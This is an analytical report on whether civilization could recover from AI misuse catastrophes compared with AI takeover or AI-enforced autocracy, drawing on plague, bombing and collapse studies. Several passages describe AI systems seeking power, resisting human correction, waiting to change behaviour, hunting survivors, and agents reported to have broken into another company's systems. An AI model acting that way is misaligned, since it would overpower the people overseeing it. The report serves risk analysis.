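# Can civilization recover? AI misuse catastrophes compared with AI takeover and entrenched autocracy

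## What the argument claims and what recovery means

Artificial intelligence could cause a worldwide disaster in several ways. People could use AI systems to kill on a large scale, for example by designing a pathogen or attacking power grids. AI systems could take control of humanity's future against human wishes. A government could hand its policing, fighting and administration to AI systems, and would then depend far less on people willing to obey it. Many people who rank these dangers worry more about AI takeover or autocracy than about an attack, even where the attack would kill more people. They argue that survivors of an attack could probably rebuild, while the rule of a hostile AI system, or of a regime that AI enforces, might never end. This report refers to that claim as the asymmetry.

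The plainest statement of the argument is *Why would misaligned AI pose a threat that we can't deal with?*, a page on AISafety.info, which specialists and volunteers write for the general public. According to the page, new technologies, cultural changes and malign actors have sometimes done great harm, but in many cases people adapted better than anyone expected, and even the worst cases did not ruin civilization for good, though some came close. A powerful enough misaligned AI system (one with goals its makers did not intend) would be a different kind of problem because, unlike a virus, which mutates but cannot plan, it would try to stop people from undoing what it had done.

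Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gave the standard reason an AI system would care about keeping control: agents much more intelligent than humans would plausibly have "instrumental incentives" to seek power over humans if their objectives were faulty. Power helps with almost any goal, so an agent may seek it without valuing it for itself. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) adds that intelligence can in principle serve any compact goal, so greater intelligence would not by itself make an AI's aims kinder.

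The historical half of this reasoning is weaker than it looks. Nobody would be alive to record a catastrophe that killed everyone, so the absence of one from history is weaker evidence that such catastrophes are unlikely. The record also comes almost entirely from a time before anyone could engineer a pathogen. The AISafety.info answer covers only misaligned AI. Human rulers have also always tried to keep power, mostly without lasting success, so extending the argument to autocracy requires showing that AI would make them better at it.

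### Two premises that can fail separately

The asymmetry rests on two premises. The recovery premise is that humanity usually recovers from a misuse catastrophe, meaning mass death or destruction that people use AI to cause. The permanence premise is that an AI takeover or an AI-enforced autocracy may be permanent once established.

Either premise can be false while the other is true. The recovery premise is false if someone releases an engineered pathogen so lethal that the survivors cannot rebuild. Misuse then belongs in the same class as takeover, however durable a takeover would be. The permanence premise is false if AI-enforced regimes split, soften or fall as other regimes have, and engineers manage to shut down rogue AI systems. If survivors also always rebuild, all of these disasters are recoverable.

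Even if both premises hold, they do not settle which danger deserves more attention, because they leave out how likely each event is. In a hypothetical case, a misuse catastrophe is ten times as likely as a takeover, and 2% of misuse catastrophes and 50% of takeovers are permanent. Relative to the probability of a takeover, the risk of permanent loss is then 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 from misuse and 0.5 from takeover, so takeover is the larger concern. If 10% of misuse catastrophes are permanent instead, the figure for misuse rises to 1.0, twice that for takeover. The ranking therefore depends on the small probability that a misuse catastrophe is permanent, which nobody has measured.

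At least one published ranking goes against the asymmetry. In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin scored scenarios for plausibility and for severity, meaning the chance that a scenario would end in existential catastrophe if it happened. War made worse by AI scored high on severity and moderate on plausibility, while expansionist, stable totalitarianism scored moderate-to-high on severity and low on plausibility. Martin called war the biggest threat. The scores are weak evidence, since Martin described them as initial intuition. The severity score for totalitarianism is also puzzling, because the scenario by definition leaves no possibility of resistance or change, which ought to make its severity the maximum. Martin seems to have lowered the score because a milder and less robust authoritarianism looked more likely. But the ranking shows that a person can take permanent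 dictatorship seriously and still think destruction is the greater danger.

The premises can also interact. One of Martin's scenarios begins with surveillance that a state needs to stop rogue actors from using dangerous AI, and ends with that surveillance becoming permanent. In another, from Boaz Barak's essay *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), a terrorist group uses AI in a serious but not catastrophic attack, the US government panics and withdraws new models from general use, the United States and China race in secret, and one side is tempted to strike first. Barak, a computer scientist, guesses that if the arrival of advanced AI goes badly, it will most likely be through a combination like this. In such cases, the lasting damage comes from the response to a survivable attack.

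### What can recover, and what can be lost

Recovery after a catastrophe can mean the return of population, industry, or the freedom to choose a better course. One can be lost or regained without another. A plague could kill a third of humanity and leave every factory standing. A war fought against infrastructure could destroy industry while most people survive, at least until the food runs out. Population and industry could both regrow under a dictatorship that permits no change of direction, which would be a full recovery if measured only by population and output.

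The two sides of the asymmetry are therefore different kinds of loss. A misuse catastrophe first kills people and destroys industry. An AI-enforced autocracy might do neither, and its subjects could be numerous and even rich. An autocracy is a government whose rulers cannot lose power through free and fair elections, and a totalitarian regime is an autocracy that also seeks to control nearly all of social and private life. Under either, people lose the ability to correct course. How bad it would be to lose that ability permanently depends partly on values, and on how bad the regime is. Martin lists the lock-in of "okay" values that nobody can later improve as a separate and much less certain kind of disaster.

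AI takeover is the more varied case, because it covers outcomes with and without human survivors. According to AISafety.info's *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, people might survive an attempt that someone stops partway, or a successful one if the AI system cared a little about humans, perhaps as part of a deal. According to the same article, a superintelligence that gained control and cared only about something alien would make the world unfit for any biological life. The permanence premise is trivially true of a takeover that kills everyone, but it needs an argument for takeovers that leave people alive and for attempts that are still incomplete.

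Four terms for the scale of a disaster often blur together:

- A *global catastrophe* does serious damage to human well-being across the world. No threshold commands general agreement.
- *Civilizational collapse* is the loss of most of the world's industry, trade and large-scale government. Billions of people might survive it, or very few.
- *Extinction* is the death of all humans, though forecasters sometimes loosen the definition: one tournament that AISafety.info discusses counted any outcome with fewer than 5,000 survivors.
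- An *existential catastrophe* permanently destroys most of humanity's potential, by extinction or otherwise.

Extinction is always an existential catastrophe. Collapse is one only if civilization never recovers, and a dictatorship is one only if it never ends or leaves the world beyond repair. Because the harm must be permanent, a death toll cannot establish that an event was existential unless everyone dies. A bloodless coup that fixes the world's politics forever may well be an existential catastrophe, while a collapse that kills 90% of humanity is not one if a flourishing civilization emerges 2,000 years later. Some readers will find this ranking strange, and it does depend on giving great weight to people who do not yet exist.

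### The exit rate

Permanence is easier to reason about as an exit rate, the chance per year that a bad state of affairs ends, than as something a regime either has or lacks. Suppose a regime has a constant 2% chance of ending each year. The probability that it lasts *n* years is 0.98ⁿ, which falls to one half after about 34 years (the regime's half-life) and to about 2 in a billion after 1,000 years.

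For a regime to have an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, its yearly exit rate *p* must satisfy (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.5. This gives a *p* of about 0.07%, roughly one twenty-ninth of 2%.

| Chance of ending per year | Half-life | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34 years | 13% | about 2 in a billion |
| 1% | 69 years | 37% | about 4 in 100,000 |
| 0.2% | 346 years | 82% | 14% |
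| 0.07% | 990 years | 93% | 50% |
| 0.01% | about 6,900 years | 99% | 90% |

The claim that an AI-enforced autocracy would be permanent therefore depends on how far AI can lower the rate at which autocracies end. Halving a 2% rate would make dictatorship considerably worse for the people living under it, but would still leave almost no chance of a thousand-year regime. A tenfold cut gives such a regime about one chance in seven. Evidence that a tool of control helps autocrats survive is therefore not enough to show permanence unless it also shows that the effect is very large.

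The calculation assumes the analyst knows the rate, which nobody does. Suppose an analyst is 90% confident that AI-enforced regimes would end at a rate of 2% a year, and gives a 10% chance to a rate of 0.01%. The probability of a thousand-year regime is then about 9%, nearly all of it from the 0.01% rate. If the analyst instead averaged the two rates to 1.8% and used that, the probability would be about 1 in 80 million. Modest doubt about whether AI changes how often autocracies end matters more here than a precise estimate of how often they have ended so far.

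The yearly chance of the regime ending may also change over time. If it starts at 2% and halves every 50 years because the regime keeps improving its methods, the yearly chances add up to a finite total, and the regime has a little under one chance in four of never ending. If the yearly chance stays constant above zero, every regime ends eventually. A regime can last forever only if its yearly chance of ending falls towards zero fast enough to keep the total finite.

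An exit may not end autocracy, because a dictator may die and leave the regime in place, and a regime may fall to another autocracy. Exit rates are therefore higher for individual rulers than for regimes, and higher for regimes than for autocracy in a country. The permanence premise concerns autocracy in a country or, strictly, over the whole world, since a free country elsewhere keeps some of humanity's options open.

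For collapse, the calculation needs one more term, because the survivors could die out before they rebuild. If they have a constant yearly chance *r* of recovering and a constant yearly chance *e* of dying out, the chance that they ever recover is *r*/(*r* + *e*). With *r* at 0.1% and *e* at 0.01%, they would recover about 91% of the time, after about 900 years on average. The recovery premise can therefore hold even if a dark age is long. It would fail if a catastrophe left people more likely to die out than to rebuild, or removed the means of rebuilding altogether.

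### Irreversibility in the documents of AI developers

Developers already use something like this distinction when they decide which risks to track. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main policy on severe risks from its models, sets five criteria for the capabilities it tracks most closely. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (not achievable at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021) and "instantaneous or irremediable". OpenAI defines the last as harm that people feel at once, or is inevitable "due to a lack of feasible measures to remediate".

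Because of the "or", an attack with a biological weapon can qualify by being sudden, whether or not the world later recovers. The threshold for severe harm is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which is far below the scale of civilization. OpenAI comes closer to the asymmetry when it explains why AI self-improvement, the ability of a system to speed up AI research, has its own category. It calls the danger "potentially irremediable", and at the highest level, Critical, it names risks to human control of the system itself. The Critical risk it names for biology is millions of deaths, with few safeguards available to society. In both cases, the document calls for halting further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI recognizes that some harms may have no remedy, but it does not rank them above mass death in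 this document.

The text dates from April 2025 and may soon be replaced. In August 2026, after its agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. Two weeks later, OpenAI still applied the existing thresholds in *Path to Astra*, which named its Astra model the first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI seems not to have published a successor to version 2 by early December 2026.

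The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies the EU's AI Act, addresses "systemic risks". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly summarizes how the company assesses and mitigates them. OpenAI also keeps the Preparedness Framework as its own approach, which includes practices that go beyond the law. The company can therefore change that framework's criterion of irremediable harm when it chooses.

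OpenAI has more recently used stronger language, stating in a proposal for common industry standards that it would be better to forgo superintelligence than to risk losing control over humanity's future, according to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, want adjustable limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. They argue that people could lose control of even a fully aligned system if its abilities went far beyond what they can understand. The proposal uses the permanence premise to justify policy, but leaves open who would enforce the limits.

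Anthropic, a rival developer, addresses the autocratic half of the premise in its constitution for Claude, which sets out how the model should behave and has a section on avoiding problematic concentrations of power. Barak shares the aim but thinks that relying on a model's character to achieve it will fail, because a model in a classified setting has too little information about the world to detect whether it is helping with a power grab. He would rather give courts, legislatures, the press and the public strong AI systems for monitoring the government.

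### Does the line between misuse and takeover hold?

Richard Ngo, who worked on the question at OpenAI, thinks the field should drop the division into misuse and misalignment. In a short talk, *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Ngo (2024) pointed out that people misuse a tool by wielding it, but would misuse an AI agent by telling it to act on its own. After that, an agent carrying out a criminal's order would look much like one pursuing its own bad aims. The technical defences overlap too, since detecting an AI system that is waiting for the right moment to change its behaviour resembles detecting one in which somebody has planted a hidden trigger. Ngo would speak instead of a "misaligned coalition", a group of humans and AI systems trying to grab power illegitimately, and would often leave open who is in charge of it.

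The objection is strong against any version of the asymmetry that depends on whether a human or an AI caused the catastrophe. AI-enforced autocracy is already a counterexample to that version, since it consists of people using AI for their own ends, which is why Martin classes it as misuse. Some of the older division survives. AISafety.info's *What about people misusing AI?* treats keeping AI from bad actors and making powerful AI safe for anyone to use as separate problems, and solving one would not guarantee solving the other. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a review of the company's rules for model behaviour, reports that OpenAI still distinguishes harmful instructions from failures that originate with the model.

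The permanence of a disaster, though, depends more on whether it leaves behind an agent that holds power and acts to keep it. A junta with an automated police force is such an agent, and so is an AI system that has taken control of the world's computing. A terrorist cell that releases a pathogen and then dies or goes to prison is not. On this reading, the asymmetry is between destroying and ruling, and it does not matter whether humans or AI systems lead the coalition.

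The distinction between actors who could destroy and actors who could rule doesn't always hold, as Ngo's example of biological weapons shows. He noted that most of the worst such weapons have probably come from military programmes, although discussions usually focus on terrorists using an openly available AI model. A state that released a pathogen after protecting its own population could both destroy and rule. The appropriate response also depends on who the attacker is. Restricting access to AI makes sense against small groups, but it leaves the strongest systems with states and large companies, which are best placed to entrench themselves. Ngo suggested that open models might help defenders against a hostile state. People who doubt that civilization would recover from a misuse catastrophe therefore have reason to favour tight control of AI, while those who fear permanent autocracy have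 reason to want it widely available.

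## Historical evidence: what happened after past mass deaths and destruction

Nobody has seen an industrial civilization recover from collapse, because no disaster has destroyed industry and government across the world. The evidence that civilization can recover comes from smaller shocks, including a plague that killed two-fifths of Europeans and some of the heaviest bombing in history. Populations recovered and people rebuilt after most of these shocks, sometimes within twenty years and sometimes only after centuries. The evidence on how free survivors were afterwards is much less encouraging.

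### European towns after the Black Death

The Black Death was an epidemic of bubonic plague that reached Sicily in October 1347 and killed about 40% of Europe's population by 1352. It left buildings and equipment intact, so it comes close to showing what the loss of people alone does to a society. *Pandemics and Cities* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2022) followed 165 towns that existed in 1300 and have estimated death rates. Together, these towns held about 60% of western Europe's urban population.

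The plague doesn't seem to have mostly struck towns already heading for decline, a pattern that would make comparisons between hard-hit and lightly hit towns misleading. Venice lost about 60% of its people and Milan 15%, and across the sample a town's death rate was unrelated to its size or access to markets. Towns suffered more if the plague reached them early in the epidemic or in the months before summer, and that timing was largely luck.

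Jedwab and colleagues found that each percentage point of plague mortality lowered a town's growth between 1300 and 1400 by 0.87 points. On that estimate, a town that lost 40% of its people was still about 35 points behind a town that lost nobody in 1400, so it had recovered very little in fifty years. By 1500 the shortfall was 0.28 points per point of mortality, or about 11 points for the same town, and by 1600 it had disappeared. Europe's total population had also recovered by about 1600, some 250 years after the plague.

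Towns recovered from the Black Death at very different speeds. *The Economic Impact of the Black Death* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2020), a survey of the research, reports that Barcelona regained its population in five years and Venice in 25. Winchester had between 5,000 and 8,000 people before the plague and 3,000 in 1377, and it did not recover. Migration explains most of the fast recoveries, since medieval towns usually had more deaths than births. People left marginal land to fill vacancies in the towns, and more than 1,300 English villages disappeared between 1350 and 1500.

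Towns therefore recovered partly by drawing people away from other places. After a worldwide catastrophe, there would be no lightly hit countryside for migrants to come from, and the town data give some evidence that wider shocks are harder to recover from. A town with 10% mortality was an estimated 8.7% smaller by 1400, or 11.5% smaller if its whole region had also lost 10%. The extra loss probably came from the breakdown of trade around the town. The long-run regional estimates are too imprecise to show whether that extra gap ever closed.

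Workers who survived the plague often earned better pay, though not at once. English real wages fell by about 20% in the first two years, while crops went unharvested and the government capped pay. Real wages then rose until the mid-fifteenth century as employers competed for scarce labour. In Florence, the real wages of unskilled workers were 87% higher by 1350. The wage records come mostly from large building sites and farms and do not show how many days people worked, so historians who call this a golden age may be overstating the gains.

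In Cairo, by contrast, real wages fell for roughly a century after the plague. Egyptian farms depended on irrigation works that needed the same upkeep however many people were left to do it. Too few survived to maintain them, so the works decayed, land flooded and harvests fell. Some farmers turned to banditry, which made repairs even harder. English farms relied on rain, and farmers could abandon the worst fields. In their need for upkeep, modern power and water systems are more like Egypt's irrigation works than England's fields, so if a society that depends on them lost many people, its output might fall by a much larger percentage than its population.

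### Cities and countryside after bombing

Bombing adds to the evidence from the plague because it destroys buildings as well as killing people. American air raids on 66 Japanese cities in the Second World War destroyed almost half of their buildings, killed about 300,000 people and made 40% of the residents homeless. In *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points*, Davis and Weinstein tested whether the damage lasted by tracking 303 cities from 1925 to 1965, most of which were almost untouched by the bombing.

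Davis and Weinstein measured each Japanese city's share of the national population and asked how far a wartime fall predicted a postwar rise. To isolate the effect of the bombing, they used only the part of the wartime change that deaths and destroyed buildings could explain. A regression coefficient of 0 would mean that cities regained none of their lost share, and −1 that they regained all of it. After allowing for prewar growth, they estimated −0.76 by 1960 and −1.03 by 1965, so the typical city had regained its relative size in less than twenty years. In a later study of 114 cities and eight manufacturing industries, they found that cities usually recovered even the particular industries they had before.

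Most of the residents these cities lost had fled and could come home. Among the 144 cities with casualties, deaths averaged only 1% of the population. Hiroshima and Nagasaki are harder tests, because the atomic bombs immediately killed about 21% and 8.5% of their residents, and fear of radiation gave outsiders a reason to stay away. Both cities returned to their prewar growth trends, though Hiroshima took a little longer than most. But Hiroshima lost only about half as large a share of its population as the average European town did in the Black Death.

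Reconstruction spending targeted at particular places contributed little to the cities' recovery. Tokyo, Osaka, Hiroshima and Nagasaki grew by 55% to 96% between 1947 and 1960, and Davis and Weinstein estimate that this spending accounted for less than one percentage point of that growth. Their measure excludes most food aid, income support and industrial subsidies because those programmes did not favour one location over another. The estimate therefore shows that the worst-hit cities needed little special treatment, but not that Japan could have recovered without outside help.

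Vietnam was much poorer and more rural than Japan, and it was bombed more heavily. Miguel and Roland (2011), in *The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam*, compared 584 districts. About 70% of the bombs and other ordnance fell on a tenth of them, and in Quang Tri, the worst-hit province, only 11 of 3,500 villages escaped bombing. Destruction on this scale could have created a poverty trap, in which people lose so much that they can no longer save and invest enough to recover. Because the United States chose its targets for reasons that might also affect later growth, Miguel and Roland predicted how much bombing each district received from its distance to the wartime border at the 17th parallel, where the fighting was heaviest. Diplomats had drawn that border in 1954 without regard to local economic prospects.

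By 2002, the bombing of Vietnam no longer affected local poverty, consumption, electricity supply, literacy or population density. In the early 1990s, consumption was still somewhat lower in heavily bombed districts, but it then grew faster there. The Vietnamese state had directed extra investment to these districts in the early 1980s, which probably helped them recover.

Laos is the counter-example, because northern villages that took more bombs were still worse off than those that took fewer forty years after the war. *The long-term causal effect of U.S. bombing missions on economic development* (Yamada and Yamada, 2021) reports this result, using night-time light in satellite images to measure economic activity in about 10,000 villages. It found no robust lasting damage in the south. About 30% of the bombs dropped on Laos failed to explode, and they still contaminate up to a quarter of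 its villages. *Apocalypse Laos* (2021) also concludes that the legacy of the bombing slowed the country's growth and its move away from farming. Unexploded bombs cannot easily explain why the regions differ, though, since southern villages took on average more than three times as many bombs per square kilometre.

Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction* reviews research that found West German cities regained their populations much as Japanese cities did, while East German cities followed a different path. The same kind of damage can have different results under different governments, so a fast recovery in one country is weak evidence of how fast another would recover.

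All of these studies compare places within one country, so they miss any harm that every place shared. If bombing had halved the population of every Japanese city at once, each city's share would have stayed the same and the regression would have found no damage. Miguel and Roland acknowledge this limit and note that income per person in 2005 was $3,256 in Vietnam and $8,666 in Thailand, which did not go through the war, although the two countries differed in many other ways. They also cite older research in which whole economies returned to their prewar growth trends 15 to 20 years after the world wars, which is better evidence for national recovery. But those countries recovered while other economies were intact and could sell them food, fuel and machines.

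### Population crashes in prehistory

Archaeology offers many more cases, with much less detail about each. Larger populations leave more hearths, bones and seeds to date, so archaeologists use the number of radiocarbon dates from a region in a given period to roughly estimate its population. *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (Philip Riris and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to 16 regional records that together span 30,000 years, and measured how far each population fell in a downturn and how well it recovered.

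Populations that had gone through more downturns tended to withstand later ones better and recover faster. Farmers and herders were more vulnerable than other groups but also recovered better. Riris and colleagues suggest that societies learned from repeated downturns, perhaps by storing food or keeping up ties with neighbours.

Some of that pattern could come from selection, because only populations that survived their early downturns could go on to have many. The dates also cannot show whether the people who filled a region after a crash descended from its earlier inhabitants, since newcomers taking over empty land would produce the same rising curve. The study therefore supports the claim that human numbers usually recover, but it provides much less evidence about whether a particular society did.

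### Who was free afterwards

The Black Death weakened lords' power over peasants in western Europe and strengthened it in eastern Europe. Around half of England's people were serfs in 1300, bound to a lord who took most of what they produced beyond subsistence. According to Jedwab and colleagues' survey, the share was about 35% in 1400, and by 1500 only a few thousand serfs remained. In eastern Europe, lords imposed or tightened serfdom after 1500 and kept it until the nineteenth century.

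Scarce labour can lead to more coercion or less, because lords gain more from forcing people to work but workers have better places to run to. English lords tried coercion, and a law of 1349 held down wages. But each lord also gained by quietly hiring his neighbours' workers at the market rate, and the lords' cooperation broke down over several decades. Peasants in eastern Europe had fewer towns to escape to. Their rulers also relied more on nobles for soldiers, so they had reason to let the nobles keep their serfs, while western kings increasingly paid for armies with taxes and loans.

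Peasants' freedom after the plague depended on whether they could leave and whom their rulers needed. Roughly the same kind of mass death helped to free one group of peasants but preceded centuries of bondage for another. Some people did not recover at all. At least 363 European towns had a Jewish community, and during the epidemic Christians who blamed Jews for the disease killed or expelled about half of Europe's Jewish communities.

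The Americas are the most serious historical case against easy optimism about recovery. *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying in the Americas after 1492* (Koch et al., 2019) combined 119 published regional estimates and put the population before Columbus at about 60 million, with a plausible range of roughly 45 to 78 million. It estimates that the population had fallen by about 90%, or some 55 million people, by 1600. Historians have long disagreed about the starting population, but few doubt that the loss was catastrophic.

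By population alone, the Americas recovered completely, and they now hold about a billion people, far more than in 1492. But the societies that suffered the loss mostly did not regain self-rule, because conquerors arrived with the disease. Some held out for a long time, such as the Mapuche of southern Chile, who kept much of their territory until the 1880s. Mexico and Peru became independent in the 1820s, but under elites of largely European descent. Indigenous peoples survive across both continents, in most places as minorities in states that others founded.

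The 90% figure includes deaths from conquest as well as disease. Conquerors killed, enslaved and displaced people, which also made hunger and infection worse. Nobody can say how far Indigenous populations would have recovered if Europeans had brought the diseases and then left, but medieval Europe's experience suggests that they would have kept far more of their independence. Plague weakened every European kingdom at about the same time, and no outside power could take them over.

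An attack with a biological weapon could also end in conquest. A state that protected its own population before the attack might rule the survivors for as long as European empires ruled the Americas, or longer.

### Luke Kemp on collapse, past and future

Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, views past collapses more favourably than most historians of empire do. In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), he uses "Goliath" for a society in which a few people dominate the rest and control their labour and resources. He argues that when such societies fell, their elites lost the most and many ordinary people did better, since they no longer paid for palaces and wars. His evidence includes skeletons from after the fall of the western Roman Empire, which are taller than those from the time of the empire, a sign of better health and diet.

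Kemp doesn't expect the next collapse to be so mild. Earlier states fell one region at a time, and their subjects could go back to farming, herding or foraging. Today's economies depend on one another, few people in rich countries could feed themselves, and some governments have nuclear weapons they might use as they collapse. He therefore accepts the recovery premise for most of history but doubts that it holds today.

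The plague supports only part of his case about the past. Wages rose in much of western Europe, and the richest tenth's share of wealth fell from 65–70% in the early fourteenth century to about 50% by 1450, though that estimate is based on a few Italian regions. But the plague did not bring down Europe's states. Jedwab and colleagues find that areas with higher mortality had fewer and larger states by 1700, so workers gained there while government grew stronger. The levelling may also have been unusual. *Epidemics, Inequality, and Poverty in Preindustrial and Early Industrial Times* surveys other severe epidemics and finds a much more complicated picture.

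Taller skeletons also have another possible explanation. When the population of a farming society falls, each survivor has more land, so people may eat better whether or not they have overthrown their rulers. Survivors' skeletons can't show whether a collapse was worth the deaths it caused. Kemp's contrast with the present seems better supported, since it rests on facts about where food comes from and who owns which weapons, but it may omit some advantages. Survivors today would inherit books, refined metal and better crops, and the models of global collapse are meant to weigh these against the loss of farming skills.

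### How far these cases reach

The share of people who farm has fallen sharply since the Black Death. Only about a tenth of Europeans lived in towns when the plague came. In Japan, about half the workforce still farmed in 1920, but only 5% did by 1998. A medieval peasant who lost his lord, bishop and nearest market still knew how to grow grain. People who now depend on fuel, fertilizer and distant harvests would face a kind of failure if they lost them that has no close parallel in the Black Death.

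Humanity's survival so far is also hard to interpret as evidence, since extinction would have left nobody to record it. Suppose humanity has been through ten shocks, each of which could have killed everyone. The chance of surviving all ten would be 35% if each shock carried a 10% risk of extinction, but about one in a thousand if each carried a 50% risk. Taken at face value, our survival therefore multiplies the odds of the lower risk relative to the higher one by about 350.

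Some philosophers reject that inference. They argue that anyone alive to ask the question would find an unbroken record of survival whichever risk was real, so the record cannot help us tell which one was. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this effect the "anthropic shadow" in a 2010 paper. Others reply that people should treat their own existence as evidence like any other fact, and the dispute remains unsettled.

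This problem affects only events that would have left nobody to study them. The ruin of a single region can leave plenty of outside witnesses, as it did in the Americas. Near misses would also remain visible. If nature often produced shocks that could kill everyone, it would presumably also produce some that killed 90% of people worldwide, and their survivors could have written about them. Recorded history contains no such event, which is fairly good evidence that natural disasters of this size are rare, whatever one thinks of the anthropic shadow. This record is much less reassuring about engineered pathogens, because a designer could aim for a combination of lethality and spread that natural diseases have not needed in order to persist.

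## Models of collapse: could survivors rebuild?

Civilization has never collapsed worldwide, so any estimate of what would follow has to come from a model. Perhaps the fullest attempt is a 2020 study by Luisa Rodriguez, a researcher paid by the Forethought Foundation to examine whether a collapse would cause human extinction within about a generation. She defined collapse as the simultaneous failure, for more than six months, of nearly all the world's industrial farming, water, power, transport, communications and effective government. She described three catastrophes and estimated who would survive each.

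| | Killed at once | Survivors | Other damage | Example | Extinction within a generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Moderate pandemic | "Exceedingly unlikely" |
| Case 2 | 90% | 800 million | Major infrastructure damage, severe cooling | Nuclear war with nuclear winter | "Very unlikely" |
| Case 3 | 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive infrastructure damage, temporary climate change | War with nuclear and biological weapons | "Fairly unlikely" |

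These phrases stood for ranges of probability. A commenter on the study quoted 1% to 10% for Case 2, and Rodriguez wrote that the added obstacles in Case 3 raised her estimate by another 10–20%, presumably percentage points. She guessed that extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000, even without damage to infrastructure or the climate.

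Rodriguez called the work a first step. By her own record, she spent between 13 and 23 hours on it, including only one or two on conflict in Case 1 and about one on natural disasters. She used popular books and expert interviews as well as academic papers. Her estimates are careful guesses, and few people have made better ones.

### Food, skills and fighting

Much of Rodriguez's argument depends on a "grace period", a term she took from Lewis Dartnell's *The Knowledge*, a guide to rebuilding technology from scratch. During this period, leftover food, fuel, medicine and tools would keep some people alive while they learned to farm, fish or hunt. She estimated that these supplies would support billions of people for several months to a year, and hundreds of millions or fewer for perhaps a decade. In Case 3, survivors would have a 50-year supply of even the scarcest goods, so most food would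 spoil before anyone could eat it.

The figure for billions of survivors is uncertain. A year later, Rodriguez told Wiblin and Harris (2021), in *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, that after a 50% loss of population, rationed supplies would last between a few days and a couple of weeks. Supplies would also depend on the season, because stocks are much lower just before the northern harvest than at the end of the year. A shorter grace period would mean many more deaths from hunger, but it would not make extinction much more likely, because some people already live without industrial food.

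Between one and two billion people are subsistence farmers. Rodriguez assumed that at least a tenth of them would keep the land and supplies they need, which very likely leaves more than 50 million people able to feed themselves. She also considered opposing evidence, such as the Franklin expedition of the 1840s, whose men died because they didn't know how to hunt in an Arctic region where Inuit communities lived well. She checked a best-selling survival handbook and found almost all the techniques that such explorers had lacked. But reading about a technique is much easier than mastering it, so the farmers are better evidence that survivors could feed themselves.

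She was less optimistic about violence. If civilization did collapse in Case 1, she expected starvation and fighting over supplies to reduce 4 billion survivors to between 10 and 100 million. She thought the fighting would then mostly stop, since attacking others would be more dangerous than sharing what was left. One reader found the collapse itself implausible because a plague that killed half of humanity would leave each survivor with twice as much farmland, fuel and machinery. Another reader, apparently from the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), replied that fear of infection would keep essential workers at home and that soldiers could not replace them.

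Other readers doubted that fighting would stop once there was enough food. People also fight for revenge or power, or because each side fears that the other will strike first. Researchers studying hurricanes and tsunamis have found more cooperation than looting, but, as Rodriguez acknowledged, the victims of those disasters could expect outside help. More violence would mean more deaths and harsher rulers, but it would lead to extinction only if it reached almost every inhabited place.

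### Why scattered survivors are hard to wipe out

Rodriguez's case is strong because people might survive in many separate places. If *n* groups each have a probability *q* of dying out, independently of the others, the chance that all of them die out is *q*ⁿ. For 80 groups that each have a 90% chance of dying out, that is 0.9⁸⁰, or about 1 in 4,600. The table applies the formula to the 800,000 survivors of Case 3.

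| How survivors live | Each group 80% likely to die out | 90% likely | 99% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 groups of 1,000 | effectively zero | effectively zero | 1 in 3,100 |
| 80 groups of 10,000 | 1 in 57 million | 1 in 4,600 | 45% |
| 8 groups of 100,000 | 17% | 43% | 92% |

Rodriguez thought 90% was the highest reasonable figure for a group of 10,000, and 80% for a group of 100,000. She also warned that the formula understates the risk if groups share dangers. Suppose there is a 5% chance of something that kills every group, such as a famine that outlasts all the stores or a pathogen that reaches everyone, while each group's overall chance of dying out stays at 90%. The chance of extinction is then just over 5%, about 230 times the earlier figure, and adding groups cannot bring it below 5%.

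The result may not hold even without a shared disaster, because nobody knows how hard life after a collapse would be. An analyst might think it equally likely that every group has an 81% chance of dying out or that every group has a 99% chance. The average is still 90%, but the chance of extinction rises to about 22%, nearly all of it from the 99% case. The 1 in 4,600 figure accounts only for differences in luck between groups, not for uncertainty about the conditions they would all face.

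The groups could also face the same threats because they live near each other. If only part of Australia remained habitable, one drought or attack might kill everyone. Limited travel would protect isolated groups from diseases that pass between people, but less so from a microbe that lives in soil or animals. This is one reason biologists worry about mirror bacteria (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of life's normal molecules). Distance is also a poor defence against an enemy who is looking for survivors. One reader of the study thought that the risk of extinction from war would come mostly from much larger future arsenals, including billions of drones that hunt people down, even in bunkers. A hostile AI system that controlled such weapons could also use them to hunt down survivors.

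The economist Robin Hanson encountered a similar problem in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (2007), which starts from the finding that deaths in wars roughly follow a power law, in which the chance of a war with severity above *s* is *ks*^(−α). The value of α is about 0.41, low enough that most of the expected deaths come from the rarest and largest wars. No recorded war has come close to killing everyone, so Hanson had to guess how the curve continues beyond the recorded wars.

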